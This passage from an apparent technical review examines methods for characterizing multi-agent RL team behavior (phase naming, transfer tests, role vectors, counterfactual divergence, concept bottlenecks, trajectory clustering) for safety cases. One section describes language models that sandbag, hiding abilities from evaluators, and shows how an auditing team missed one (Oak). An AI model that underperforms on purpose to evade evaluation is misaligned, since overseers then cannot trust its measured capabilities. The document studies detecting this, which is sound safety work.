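The contrast is large, but random agents are a weak comparison. Their episodes averaged 19 steps, against 83 for trained agents, so they had less time to show any behavior. If a random attacker had 83 steps and flanked at its observed rate per step, it would flank in roughly 43% of episodes.

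A more serious problem with the tandem count is that its definition covers only lane and timing, although the tactic is supposed to be a sturdy unit shielding a destructive one behind it. An attacker that created a unit at every step in a random lane would repeat the previous lane a tenth of the time, or about 8.2 times in 83 steps. The trained attacker averaged 8.01. It may not have created units that often, since each one uses energy, and the study does show an example of a real shield. But we can't tell from the count alone whether the attacker learned a formation or just learned to send units quickly. A better comparison would keep the trained attacker's units and their timing but shuffle the lanes.

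Even with perfect definitions, counting has the same main limitation as probing, because someone has to choose beforehand what to look for. The study describes a third attacker tactic, "rusher", in which very fast units race past the defenders, but does not count it. The table also would not reveal a fourth tactic that nobody had noticed.

Counting forbidden outcomes avoids part of this problem. For the patrol drones, counting the episodes in which one side of the fence was never watched would reveal the gap in the north, whatever maneuver caused it. This would still work only if the tests included the rare condition and the designers had thought to forbid that outcome.

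### Would another observer agree?

The hide-and-seek, FortAttack and *Co-Evolving Complexity* papers don't report a test in which independent observers sort the same episodes. The nearest evidence comes from recent work on language-model agents, where researchers label transcripts and measure their agreement. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more people.

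Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when the behavior is rare. Suppose two observers watch 1,000 patrol episodes and each marks a different one as abnormal. They agree on 99.8% of episodes, but kappa is about zero.

Agreement between labelers tends to fall as labels become more specific. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labeled 20 sentences describing what agents do, and reached a kappa of 0.87 on broad actions and 0.72 on more specific ones. Agreement is also lower on harder material. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people labeled 536 failures of language-model teams. All three chose exactly the same set of categories in 52% of cases, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.574. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), agreement among four experts was lowest, at 0.398, on one of four types of coordination failure, because they set different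 thresholds for what counted.

Observers would probably agree on whether hiders had built a fort, but they might well disagree about whether guards were spreading or "spreading smartly". The word "deceive" is hard to apply even with messages to read and a written rubric. *Four Bridges* (2026) measured deception in a game between language-model agents, and three annotators reached an alpha of 0.71 on 24 runs, a level of agreement that researchers conventionally treat as tentative. FortAttack's attackers exchange no messages, so an observer can judge only by their movements.

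High agreement would show that people can apply a list consistently, but two observers given the same six names could agree perfectly and both overlook a seventh behavior. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used a better procedure, in which three annotators first described what went wrong in 200 failed discussions without seeing the list of labels. The researchers then found that 93.4% of these errors fitted one of their specific labels. The other 6.6% roughly indicate what the list lacks, but only for errors that a human reader notices. Researchers could do the same with recordings of trained teams.

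### Other runs and later checkpoints

The hide-and-seek phases come from three training runs. If a quarter of random starts led to a different sequence of strategies, there would be a 42% chance (0.75³) that none of the three runs showed it. *Co-Evolving Complexity* has 100 runs but reports averages over them. A flanking rate of 94% could mean that every attacker flanks in 94% of its episodes, or that 94 attackers always flank and 6 never do. Publishing the rate for each run would show which is true and, in the second case, identify the six attackers to study.

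A description can also become outdated within hours. At the default training speed of nearly 4 million episodes an hour, the change from ramp use to ramp defense took less than three hours. Freezing the policy avoids this, as long as the team in use runs on the checkpoint the researchers examined.

A phase name describes the newest strategy a policy shows, but even a frozen policy may not carry out that strategy in every episode. After the hiders learned to lock all the boxes, smaller teams often ran out of time and left some unlocked. The policy had reached the "surf defense" phase, but whether a team was defended against surfing depended on how many hiders it had.

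## Testing learned skills on new tasks (2019 onward)

Naming phases works only while people can follow what a team is doing. Baker and colleagues expected this to become impractical as environments grew, and proposed transfer tests as a substitute. A transfer test is a new task with the same objects and actions as the old one. If trained agents learn it faster than a suitable comparison, they are presumably reusing something they learned earlier.

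### How the test works

A policy network has a large body, which turns everything an agent has observed, h, into a list of features f(h), and a last layer, which turns those features into a probability for each action:

π(a | h) = softmax(W f(h) + b).

Baker and colleagues kept the body of the network trained on hide-and-seek, replaced the final layer's weights and biases with random numbers, and trained the whole network on the new task. The agent therefore starts out acting more or less at random, so any advantage over an agent trained from scratch must come from the features learned in hide-and-seek.

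"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" (2019) compares a network trained on hide-and-seek with two others of the same design. One started with random weights, and the other had trained on curiosity rewards, which an agent earns by reaching situations it has seldom visited. In the usual form of this reward, the Nth visit earns an amount proportional to 1/√N, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. The curiosity comparison matters because a network may learn to recognize boxes and ramps through long practice among them, even without playing hide-and-seek.

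In object counting, unlike the other four tests, the researchers froze the policy and trained only a classifier to extract the answer from it, much like the probes used on the Capture the Flag agents. A good score shows only that the network retains the count.

### Small advantages on three of five tasks

Each test involves a single agent.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
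|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes move left or right behind a wall, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity-trained agents |
| Lock and return | Find and lock one box among six rooms, then go back to the start | Slightly better than both comparisons |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes will lock, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both comparisons |
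| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both comparisons |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a fixed cylinder with three long boxes and five cubes | Same final reward as untrained agents, but slightly slower to learn |

These results come from three training runs per task, or six for construction from blueprint, where the runs varied more. That is very few for detecting small differences. If pretraining made no difference, all three pretrained runs would still beat all three comparison runs in one case out of 20. Over five independent tests, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With six runs on each side, all six pretrained runs would beat all six comparison runs by chance in only one case out of 924, so a modest amount of extra training would have made the tests much more informative.

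Baker and colleagues also tested checkpoints from each of the six phases of hide-and-seek. Later checkpoints did better on lock and return and on sequential lock, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of improving memory. That interpretation is reasonable, but agents from late phases have also had more practice with ramps, which sequential lock requires. Performance on object counting rose and fell with no lasting trend.

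Performance on the two construction tasks was uncorrelated with progress through the phases. This is odd because hiders start building forts in the second phase, so a test that measured box-handling skill ought to show some improvement then.

### The shelter test

Shelter construction is the most informative of the five tasks because the researchers already knew that the agents had the skill it required. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents had moved objects precisely enough in hide-and-seek to build a shelter. After a small amount of training on the new task, they still couldn't use that skill. Someone who had seen only the transfer scores would have concluded that hide-and-seek taught the agents nothing useful about building shelters.

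The label may have been too broad. A hider closes the gaps around itself, often with the help of a wall or a teammate, while the test requires a lone agent to enclose something else. The agents may never have had a general skill of building shelters, in which case the test correctly showed this. If so, a transfer test measures something narrower than people are likely to read into it, and it does not measure the agents' behavior in the original game, which is what a safety case is about.

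Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills are entangled, meaning that the network does not store "put a box here" separately from everything else it does in the game, so fine-tuning (further training of an already trained network) has trouble extracting the useful part. They conjecture that hide-and-seek training helped on tasks where agents could reuse features, such as a good internal representation of where objects are, and that the other tasks required reusing skills.

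The conjecture is plausible, but the researchers formed it after seeing the results, and the result for construction from blueprint doesn't fit it well. That task also depends on putting boxes in exact places, and the pretrained agents did slightly better on it. If features alone explain that advantage, it is unclear why the same features didn't help with building shelters.

### Other reasons for a failed test

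Fine-tuning can also destroy the skill it is supposed to reveal. In *ADEPT*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm and hand to pick up objects and move them into a target position. The trained policy could already do the first part of a new task that required inserting a peg into a hole. When the researchers fine-tuned it on that task with ordinary settings, its success on that first part fell to 0% within a few updates.

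The main cause of the collapse was the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network. All 20 runs at the higher rate collapsed, across four versions of the procedure. With a rate one hundredth as large and two preparatory steps, all five runs reached the final difficulty level. A researcher who tried only the ordinary settings would have found no sign of a skill that was certainly present before the first update. An untrained network has no skill to lose, so it is a misleading comparison in such a case. Repeating the shelter test at several learning rates would show whether something similar happened to the hide-and-seek agents.

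Agents may also forget selectively. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) reports that fine-tuned agents quickly lose skills needed in the parts of a new task that they don't reach early on. An agent with a random last layer will rarely place the final box of a shelter at first. By the time it does, earlier updates may have erased what it knew about closing the last gap.

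A third possibility is that long training leaves a network less able to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) suggests this may have happened to agents that played one Atari game for 200 million steps before switching to another. Their earlier training either made no difference or slowed them down. In other comparisons in the same paper, the effect of earlier training depended heavily on the choice of tasks. For one common algorithm, practice on Space Invaders raised the average score on Breakout from 4.15 to 5.45 but lowered the score on Pong from 11.78 to 5.89.

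### What a pass or a failure supports

A failed transfer test is weak evidence that a skill is absent. Suppose agents pass a test half the time when they have the skill and a fifth of the time when they don't. An analyst who initially gave the skill a 50% chance of being present would lower that to 38% after a failure and raise it to 71% after a pass.

Passing a test on a new task is also ambiguous. The agents may have reused only their perception, as Baker and colleagues suspect, or they may have learned the skill during the test. When Lee and colleagues gave their pretrained robot a dinner plate, it could reach for the plate but never grasped it. With further training, it learned to grasp plates, and to flip an upside-down plate and pick it up again. Someone who examined the robot only after this training might have credited the original policy with both abilities.

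A further difficulty for exclusion claims is that a transfer test measures what agents can learn to do, while an unwanted strategy is something they actually do. The three patrol drones might learn to guard an unfamiliar site very quickly, but the designers would learn nothing from this about whether the drones abandon the north side of the fence, since doing so takes no ability beyond those used in ordinary patrolling. A transfer test helps only when the unwanted strategy depends on an ability the team might not have, as box surfing depends on climbing a ramp, and even then the argument for safety would rest on the team having failed the test.

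### Bringing out abilities that language models hide

Researchers have studied the same problem more thoroughly in language models. A model that does badly on a test of computer hacking, for example, may lack the skill, or it may be performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. They want to know whether further training would bring out the hidden skill.

To test whether they can bring out a model's hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. Experimenters can use the password to see the ability they are trying to recover, whereas the hide-and-seek researchers knew their agents' abilities only from watching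 them. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. Training on one locked ability could also unlock others, including some locked with different passwords. Greenblatt and colleagues warned that this training may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, describes a harder version of the problem, set up as a contest. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to identify those two. The blue team classified one of the five models correctly when it was not allowed to train them, and two when it was.

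The blue team's best method was to fine-tune a model on a single correct solution from a stronger model and look for a large improvement. This exposed Cedar, a model that underperformed on many kinds of task. Fine-tuning on one example always raised Cedar's score above the level it reached with its password.

The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges that involved tools. The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on one of those. It trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no improvement in hacking, and classified the model as benign. After the game, a single hacking demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so the demonstration's effect was much larger than the ability Oak had been hiding.

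Like the patrol drones, Oak behaved badly only under a narrow condition, and training under other conditions did not expose the behavior. An auditor who doesn't know the condition has to train on many different tasks and hope one is close enough to reveal the behavior.

Honest models improved too, which made large gains hard to interpret. One gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, but their opponent always played the same way, so a model could succeed by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

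Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend training on the evaluation task as a precaution. This makes sense for measuring a model's abilities accurately. It is less useful for characterization, because retraining produces a different policy, and its good performance doesn't establish what the original was doing. The experiment was also small, with one blue team and ten models in all, including a practice round, and the researchers say they cannot estimate a detection rate from it.

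Results are more mixed for models built to resist this kind of recovery. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that some withstood reinforcement learning but not supervised examples. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report one that withstood modest amounts of further training but eventually gave way.

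Whether a hidden ability can be recovered also seems to depend on how the model learned to hide it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) intervened inside the network and recovered at least 94% of the lost performance in each of eleven password-locked models. The same approach mostly failed on a variant that had learned to underperform through reinforcement learning, working in only one of four usable runs.

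### From one language model to a team

All of these studies concern single language models. Their most encouraging result, recovery from one demonstration, probably applies poorly to teams like the hide-and-seek agents. A language model has learned from text on many subjects, so one example may be enough to redirect an ability it already uses in many contexts, whereas the hide-and-seek agents had learned everything in one game. This difference may explain why a single example restored Cedar's abilities while much more training failed to bring out shelter building.

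Demonstrations are also harder to obtain for a team. Taylor and colleagues could ask a stronger model for a correct answer. A demonstration for three drones has to specify what each one does at every moment, and there may be no expert team to copy. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which carries the risk of damage that Lee and colleagues found. Most trained teams acquired their strategies through reinforcement learning, so the variant that mostly resisted recovery may resemble them more closely than the password-locked models do, although the evidence comes from only four runs.

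Some abilities belong to the team and not to any one member, such as the hiders' passing of a box from one to another. None of the five transfer tests could have revealed such an ability, because each had only one agent. Testing the whole team on a new task would be better, but the cause of a failure would be unclear. Each member has to adjust to teammates who are also learning, so a failure could mean that the team never had the skill or that its members lost coordination during the test. If the members share a policy, a demonstration meant for one changes the behavior of all of them.

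Teams of language-model agents are a more promising case, since each member is the kind of model studied in these experiments. One demonstration might well show that an agent can write an exploit it had claimed it couldn't. But training agents one at a time can't show whether several of them would divide the work of an attack among themselves.

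## Role codes, team statistics and interventions (2020 to 2023)

Naming phases, clustering play and testing skills all start with a finished team that was not designed to be easy to describe. Between 2020 and 2023, some researchers built part of the description into the agents, either as a numerical code for each agent's role or as a list of named facts that the agent must estimate before acting. Others used ordinary agents, changed one thing in the game at a time and measured how a player's choices changed.

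### A role vector for each agent

In *ROMA*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020) trained teams to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with each unit as an agent. A network called the role encoder takes an agent's current observation and outputs a bell-shaped distribution over latent vectors of three numbers. The agent's role is a random draw from that distribution. A second network converts the role into some of the weights of the network that chooses the agent's actions, so agents with similar roles follow similar rules. Each agent draws a new role at every step, so its role can change during a battle.

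Nothing in this design makes the vectors meaningful, so training adds two terms to the usual loss (the quantity that training tries to minimize):

L = L_TD + λ_I L_I + λ_D L_D.

L_TD is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. The weights λ_I and λ_D are small, 0.0001 and 0.01.

L_I is meant to make roles identifiable from behavior:

L_I = E[ D_KL( p(ρ | o) ‖ q(ρ | τ, o) ) ].

Here E is an average over recorded play, o is the agent's current observation, τ is everything it observed and did before, and ρ is its role. The role encoder supplies p, and another network supplies q, a guess at the same distribution based on the agent's history. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

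D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P ln(P / Q),

which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. Minimizing L_I therefore makes an agent's role predictable from its past behavior.

Wang and colleagues derive this term as a way to raise the mutual information between role and history, given the current observation. But the role depends only on the current observation, so this mutual information is always zero and can't be raised. The term can still be useful because the guessing network in their implementation takes only the history as input, so the loss discourages roles that change erratically from one step to the next.

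L_D ties roles to specialized behavior by comparing every pair of agents i and j:

L_D = E[ ‖D‖ − Σ min( q(ρᵢ | τⱼ, oⱼ) + dᵢⱼ, U ) ].

The number dᵢⱼ is a dissimilarity that another network learns to assign to the two agents' histories. D is the table of these numbers, ‖D‖ is its overall magnitude, and U is a ceiling of 1. A pair can reach the ceiling if the agents' roles are so alike that j's history predicts i's role. Otherwise the network has to assign the pair a large dissimilarity, which increases ‖D‖ and therefore the loss. The loss is lowest when the agents form a few tight groups with large distances between the groups.

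With five training runs per map, ROMA did substantially better than five earlier algorithms. On one of the hardest maps, a team trained without the extra terms never won a battle. L_D accounted for most of the gain, while L_I alone helped only slightly. Enlarging the network of QMIX, the algorithm that ROMA builds on, did not produce the same improvement.

On that map, a team of one Medivac (a unit that heals others), two Marauders and seven Marines faces a stronger team of twelve units. The role vectors were random when training began. After 6 million steps, the Medivac's vector had moved away from the others and the team had started to win. By 10 million steps, the Marines' and Marauders' vectors had also separated, and the win rate had risen further.

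Roles also formed among identical units. In a battle of ten Marines against eleven, the vectors first grouped by position, as the Marines spread into an arc. A few steps later, the vectors grouped by remaining health. The healthiest Marines moved forward to draw fire while the others backed away and shot from a distance.

### Roles that the training asks for

The learned dissimilarities, scaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.96 between units of different types and 0.08 between units of the same type. Wang and colleagues suggest that a threshold on this dissimilarity could determine when a behavior counts as a role.

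L_D pushes the network toward this gap, with pairs either very close or very far apart, so the dissimilarity isn't an independent measurement of how differently the units behave. Neat roles in a ROMA team are good evidence that the training worked as intended, but weak evidence that a team trained without these terms would also have them.

Even within a ROMA team, the vectors may be less informative than they look. The encoder computes them from observations that include health and position, so a grouping by health could partly reflect that input. The behavior of the healthy and injured Marines, which matches the grouping, is better evidence. A direct test would be to give an injured Marine the role vector of a healthy one and check whether it advances. ROMA's design makes this easy, but Wang and colleagues report no such test. Their comparison with a version lacking the extra terms shows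 that those terms help a team win, but not that the roles are the reason.

Later methods are circular in the same way. *R3DM* (2025) sorts agents into roles by their behavior, then trains their role vectors to be similar within a role and different between roles. *ExRole* (2026) clusters records of earlier teamwork between language-model agents, turns each cluster into a role and trains the agents to act in those roles. The role names are interpretations of the clusters. An analyst who finds the same roles in the trained team has mostly recovered the training design.

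A clear division of labor would not show that a team is safe. The three patrol drones divide their work clearly even when they abandon the north fence.

### Measuring teamwork in simulated football

In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), Liu, Lever and colleagues at DeepMind studied roles in a team whose players had no role vectors. They trained players with 56 controllable joints for two-against-two matches. The players first learned to move by imitating human motion capture, then practiced drills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally spent six weeks playing matches within a population of 16. Each team consisted of two copies of one player with a shared policy.

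The researchers measured division of labor as

1 − (share of time both teammates are within 2 meters of the ball) / (share of time at least one is).

If at least one teammate is near the ball 60% of the time and both are near it 9% of the time, the result is 1 − 9/60 = 0.85. The statistic fell during roughly the first day of training, as both teammates learned to chase the ball and crowded around it. It then rose past 0.85 by the end of training.

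This number measures only the absence of crowding. A player lying on the ground at the far end of the pitch would give its team a perfect score whenever its teammate had the ball. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured passing. By the end of training, 6% of touches were passes of at least 5 meters, and about 40% of those traveled more than 10 meters. They also used a measure from human football analytics that estimates how likely a player without the ball is to receive a pass and score. This measure improved too, although the reward did not include it. These results make it unlikely that the second player was idle.

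It is less clear whether the division of labor was emergent. A player gets one of the training rewards for running toward the ball, but only if it is the closest player on its team. Liu and colleagues say that their simple rewards do not encourage coordination directly, which is fair, since the players also crowded the ball under this reward. But the restriction removes one reason for the other player to join the chase. Retraining with both players rewarded for running at the ball would show how much the restriction mattered.

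The statistics describe the best three players in a population, and their error bars cover variation between matches, not between training runs. Liu and colleagues trained three separate populations, which all reached a similar standard of play, but equally strong teams can still divide the work differently.

### Moving one player to see whether another reacts

Two players who stay apart may be responding to each other, or may just have different habits. To separate these possibilities, Liu and colleagues used counterfactual policy divergence, a technique introduced for simpler players in Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*. They took a game situation, moved one object to a random place on the pitch, and left everything else alone. They then compared the player's action probabilities before and after:

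CPD(b) = E[ D_KL( π(· | o′) ‖ π(· | o) ) ],

where o is what the player observes originally and o′ is what it observes once object b has moved. Suppose a player would turn left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. If moving its teammate changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04. If the choice becomes an even split, the divergence is about 0.51.

The players became more sensitive to one another during training. After about five hours, the ball had 40 times as much influence on a player as its teammate did, and 700 times as much as either opponent. By the end of training, the ball had less than 5 times the teammate's influence and about 10 times that of either opponent.

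This is causal evidence about the trained policy itself, which the statistics on crowding and passing can't provide. But a player can be sensitive to its teammate without cooperating. It may watch its teammate only to avoid a collision. In this game, it also needs to know where its teammate is to judge whether running at the ball will benefit itself.

Liu and colleagues also limited the measurement to the first moment of a match, with the player's memory set to a random state, so that the two sets of probabilities would be comparable. The measurement therefore misses influence that builds up during play, such as a response to a run the teammate began three seconds earlier. The result is an average over situations, so a strong reaction that occurs in one situation in 1,000 adds almost nothing to it.

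A staged passing test gave weaker evidence of cooperation. The researchers placed one player deep in its own half with the ball, a teammate on one wing and two defenders in the middle. Always kicking toward the teammate's side would score 100%, and ignoring the teammate would score about 50%. The players scored below 50% early in training and 60% at the end. They had learned something about passing, but they often didn't pass even in a situation designed to favor it.

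The same technique could test interpretations of individual plays, such as FortAttack's "deceive". *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) describes a four-legged attacker that "waits patiently to attract the defender's attention". Moving the defender in the simulator would test that interpretation.

### Policies that estimate named facts before acting

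Counterfactual policy divergence changes the world outside the agent. Concept bottleneck policies allow a researcher to change what the agent takes to be true. The network first estimates a list of concepts, meaning facts that a person has named in advance, such as a teammate's position. It then chooses an action from those estimates:

π(a | o) = g(a | f(o)),

where f turns the observation into concept estimates and g turns the estimates into action probabilities.

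*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) used such a layer for robots playing tag, so that an operator could correct a robot's mistaken estimates during play. Some versions also had a side channel for information outside the named concepts. These versions were less limited by the list of concepts, but an operator could not correct errors in the side channel.

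Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a doctoral dissertation, used the bottleneck to characterize teams. The agents played simple grid-based games, and the simulator supplied the true value of each concept during training. The loss was

L = L_RL + λ L_C,

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, L_C is the error in the concept estimates and λ sets how much that error counts. After training, Grupen overwrote one estimate at a time with a fixed value and measured how far the reward fell. A large fall means that the agent needed that estimate to play well.

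In a cooking game, one pair of agents split the work, with one collecting tomatoes and the other handling dishes. When Grupen overwrote each agent's estimates about its teammate, this pair's reward collapsed. The same change did not reduce the reward of another pair, whose agents cooked separately on opposite sides of the kitchen. Overwriting the estimates one at a time showed that the cooperating agents depended almost entirely on which way the teammate was facing, and hardly at all on where it was.

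### Finding an attacker and a defender

Grupen also trained two red agents and two blue agents in a grid version of Capture the Flag, and repeated the overwriting test during training. The red team was losing at around checkpoint 45 and had begun to win by checkpoint 55, but the reward curve did not show how.

Red's reward fell when Grupen overwrote the first red agent's estimates about itself, one of the blue agents or its own flag. Overwriting its estimate of the blue flag's position did not have this effect. For the second red agent, the reward fell when Grupen overwrote its estimates about any of the players or either flag. Grupen concluded that the first agent was defending the base against a blue attacker and that the second was traveling between the bases to capture the flag. A recorded game from the same point in training showed the agents in these roles.

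The overwriting test shows which estimates each agent depended on. Labeling an agent an "attacker" or a "defender" is a further inference from that pattern. The recording was essential for this inference because an agent that followed the blue attacker around the map might depend on the same estimates as one that guarded the base.

### What the concepts cost

With λ at 0.5 or below, agents with the bottleneck performed as well as agents trained with the same algorithm and no concept loss. Above 0.75 their reward fell, and at 5 or more it dropped to zero in every environment except the easiest kitchen. At those settings, learning to estimate facts interfered with learning to play. Grupen used a λ of 0.1 for the cooking tests, so any loss of reward there was probably negligible.

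The larger drawback is that designers must choose the concepts before training and need a simulator that can label them. They can't add a bottleneck to an existing team without retraining it, and the retrained team may learn a different strategy. Grupen retrained the cooks without the concept of orientation, and they came to rely on whether the teammate was holding soup.

The estimates may also contain hidden information, since a network could in principle encode it in the decimals of a position estimate. Grupen tested for this by replacing every estimate with the true value. If the estimates contained only guesses at the true values, this should not have lowered the reward and might have raised it. The reward fell slightly, which suggests that the estimates contained a little extra information.

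An overwritten value may also disrupt the network simply because it is unfamiliar. Grupen repeated the orientation test with values typical of normal play, and the reward still collapsed, so the collapse does not depend on the orientation value itself being unfamiliar. But a typical orientation can still be unfamiliar in combination with the other estimates, for example if a teammate appears to be collecting tomatoes while facing away from them.

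### Observing a role and intervening on its cause

Grupen's experiments with pursuers chasing a faster evader show that observed roles can be misleading. The clearest roles appeared in a team whose members could not see one another, where each pursuer always caught the evader from its own fixed angle. That team failed once its speed dropped to 80% of the evader's. Pursuers that could see one another kept to their angles less strictly but still succeeded at half the evader's speed.

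Observation can also suggest coordination where none exists. Some of Grupen's pursuers followed a fixed rule that sent them straight toward the evader and ignored their teammates. At low speeds they happened to form a triangle around it, and a statistic that measures how strongly one agent's actions influence another's rose slightly. Grupen calls this "phantom coordination". Counterfactual policy divergence would not indicate coordination here, because moving a teammate would not change what these pursuers do.

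The effects of interventions can also be misread. In Clean Up, agents gather fruit that grows only if someone cleans a river. Agent 1 relied on Agent 4, which cleaned the river, to judge when fruit would appear. When concepts were overwritten, Agent 1 lost these estimates and strayed into Agent 2's path, so the two agents' rewards changed together. That change could be mistaken for a sign that they were coordinating, but Grupen built a graph linking interventions that had similar effects and found no link between the two agents' estimates of each other.

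Overwriting an estimate may have no effect even though the agent uses it, because another concept supplies the same fact. Erasing information from a network has the same limitation. A researcher who watches only the reward will also miss any unwanted strategy that doesn't reduce it. Grupen's graphs partly address this by recording idle time and the distance between agents as well.

The patrol drones show how a test based on average reward can give the wrong answer. Grupen proposes finding lazy agents by overwriting an agent's estimates about itself, which should make a useful agent do worse. If this made the gate drone drift away, the score in an ordinary episode would stay at 1, because the two circling drones guard all four sides on their own. In the one episode in 1,000 when the circling drones abandon their circuit, the south side would go unguarded as well as the north, and the score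 would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. The average loss would be 0.00025, so the gate drone would look lazy even though it matters a great deal in the episodes that worry the designers.

Researchers could also use the same technique to expose the unwanted strategy. Suppose the drones had a concept bottleneck that included a strong north wind and a vehicle at the gate. Setting only one of these concepts to "yes" would usually change nothing. Setting both would send the drones into the bad pattern in every episode and lower the score from 1 to 0.75, so a researcher would not have to wait for the rare episodes in which both conditions occur together.

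The search for the right pair is manageable. With 20 yes-or-no concepts, there are 760 ways to set two of them, and each would need only a few test episodes because the effect is so large. There are 9,120 ways to set three. Some of these settings would describe impossible situations and produce failures that could never happen in use, so someone would have to check whether each failure found was realistic.

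A strict bottleneck would also support the exclusion claim in a way that ordinary observation can't, because a policy without memory or a side channel can respond only to what its concept estimates contain. This holds only if the estimates carry no other information, and Grupen's test showed a small leak. For example, a drone that never received "vehicle at the gate" as a concept might still learn to signal it through a slight error in its estimate of its own position.

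## Clustering whole trajectories without labels (2022 onward)

Role vectors and concept bottlenecks must be added before training. Omidshafiei and colleagues wanted to analyze teams that others had already trained. Their Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer (MOHBA) uses only recorded states and actions, and needs no rewards, labels or access to the agents' networks. It also groups whole episodes, so it can keep slow patterns that two-second clips lose.

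### One vector for the team and one for each agent

MOHBA compresses each trajectory into several latent vectors of four or eight numbers. A joint vector z describes what the team did together, and each agent i has its own vector zᵢ. The model assumes that the joint vector influences the agents' vectors, and that an agent's vector and the current state determine how it acts. Training maximizes

J = E[ Σ ln πᵢ(aᵢ | s, zᵢ) ] − β E[ Σ D_KL( q(zᵢ | τ) ‖ p(zᵢ | z) ) ] − β E[ D_KL( q(z | τ) ‖ p(z) ) ].

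Here τ is the trajectory, s is the state, and aᵢ is the action of agent i. The encoder networks compute the distributions q from the whole trajectory, and the distributions p are the model's priors. D_KL is the KL divergence, which ROMA also uses, and β is a weight set to 0.0001 or 0.01.

In the first term, πᵢ is the model's imitation of the agent's policy, learned from the recordings. The term is high when the imitation is likely to take the same actions as the agent. An agent's vector therefore has to contain whatever the state doesn't explain, such as which of several hills the agent is heading for.

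The middle term penalizes agent vectors that are hard to predict from the joint vector. This links the two levels, so an analyst who selects a group of similar episodes can also see what each agent did in them.

The last term pulls the joint vectors toward a mixture of eight Gaussians, the same kind of model that produced the 32-cluster fingerprints in Capture the Flag. MOHBA learns the Gaussians and the vectors together, which encourages the episodes to form separate groups.

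### What it found in simple games

Omidshafiei and colleagues collected 25,000 trajectories from the 50 training runs of their hill-climbing game, in which an agent earns the same reward on any of three hills. One group of joint vectors held episodes from early in training, before the agents had settled on a hill. In another group, all three agents went to the top-left hill. In a third, two agents went to the bottom-left hill and one went to the right-hand hill.

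The joint vectors also distinguished the two runs that had earned similar rewards through different behavior, and the individual agents' vectors showed which two agents differed. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar for single foraging agents, where large differences between agents with wide and narrow fields of view were not visible in final performance.

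In the coordination game, two agents move between regions A and B. Both earn a point per step if they are both in A or if one is in A and the other in B, and nothing otherwise. Over 50 runs, each agent learned to use both regions, which would allow four combinations. The joint vectors formed three main groups, one for each combination that earns reward. Clustering the agents separately would have produced "A" and "B" groups for each agent but would not have shown which behaviors went together.

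The absence of a fourth group doesn't prove that the agents never met in B. About 12% of the 20,000 trajectories earned less than half the highest observed reward. The researchers checked that these were mostly random movement from early in training, but they could include a few failed meetings in B that didn't form their own group.

A more useful discovery came from a simulated ant whose four legs are separate agents. The researchers watched one cluster of episodes with middling rewards and saw that one leg had learned to walk fairly well while the other three stayed still. Nobody had labeled this behavior beforehand, and it would matter to designers worried about lazy agents.

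### How much the vectors retain

Omidshafiei and colleagues compared MOHBA with two simpler methods. One was a recurrent network (an LSTM) trained to predict the next action, and its final memory state represented the episode. The other was a flat autoencoder, with a joint vector but no vectors for individual agents. Action-prediction loss measures how far the reconstructed actions are from the real ones. Cluster tightness is the average distance between a trajectory and the mean trajectory of its cluster, and lower values are better for both measures.

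| Method | Hills: action loss | Hills: tightness | Coordination: action loss | Coordination: tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.8 | 0.47 | 2.9 | 0.34 |
| Flat autoencoder | 6.9 | 0.18 | 5.0 | 0.16 |
| MOHBA | 1.3 | 0.17 | 2.4 | 0.16 |

MOHBA reproduces the agents' actions best. Part of this advantage may come from using more numbers, since it has a vector for each agent while the flat autoencoder has a single vector for all the agents.

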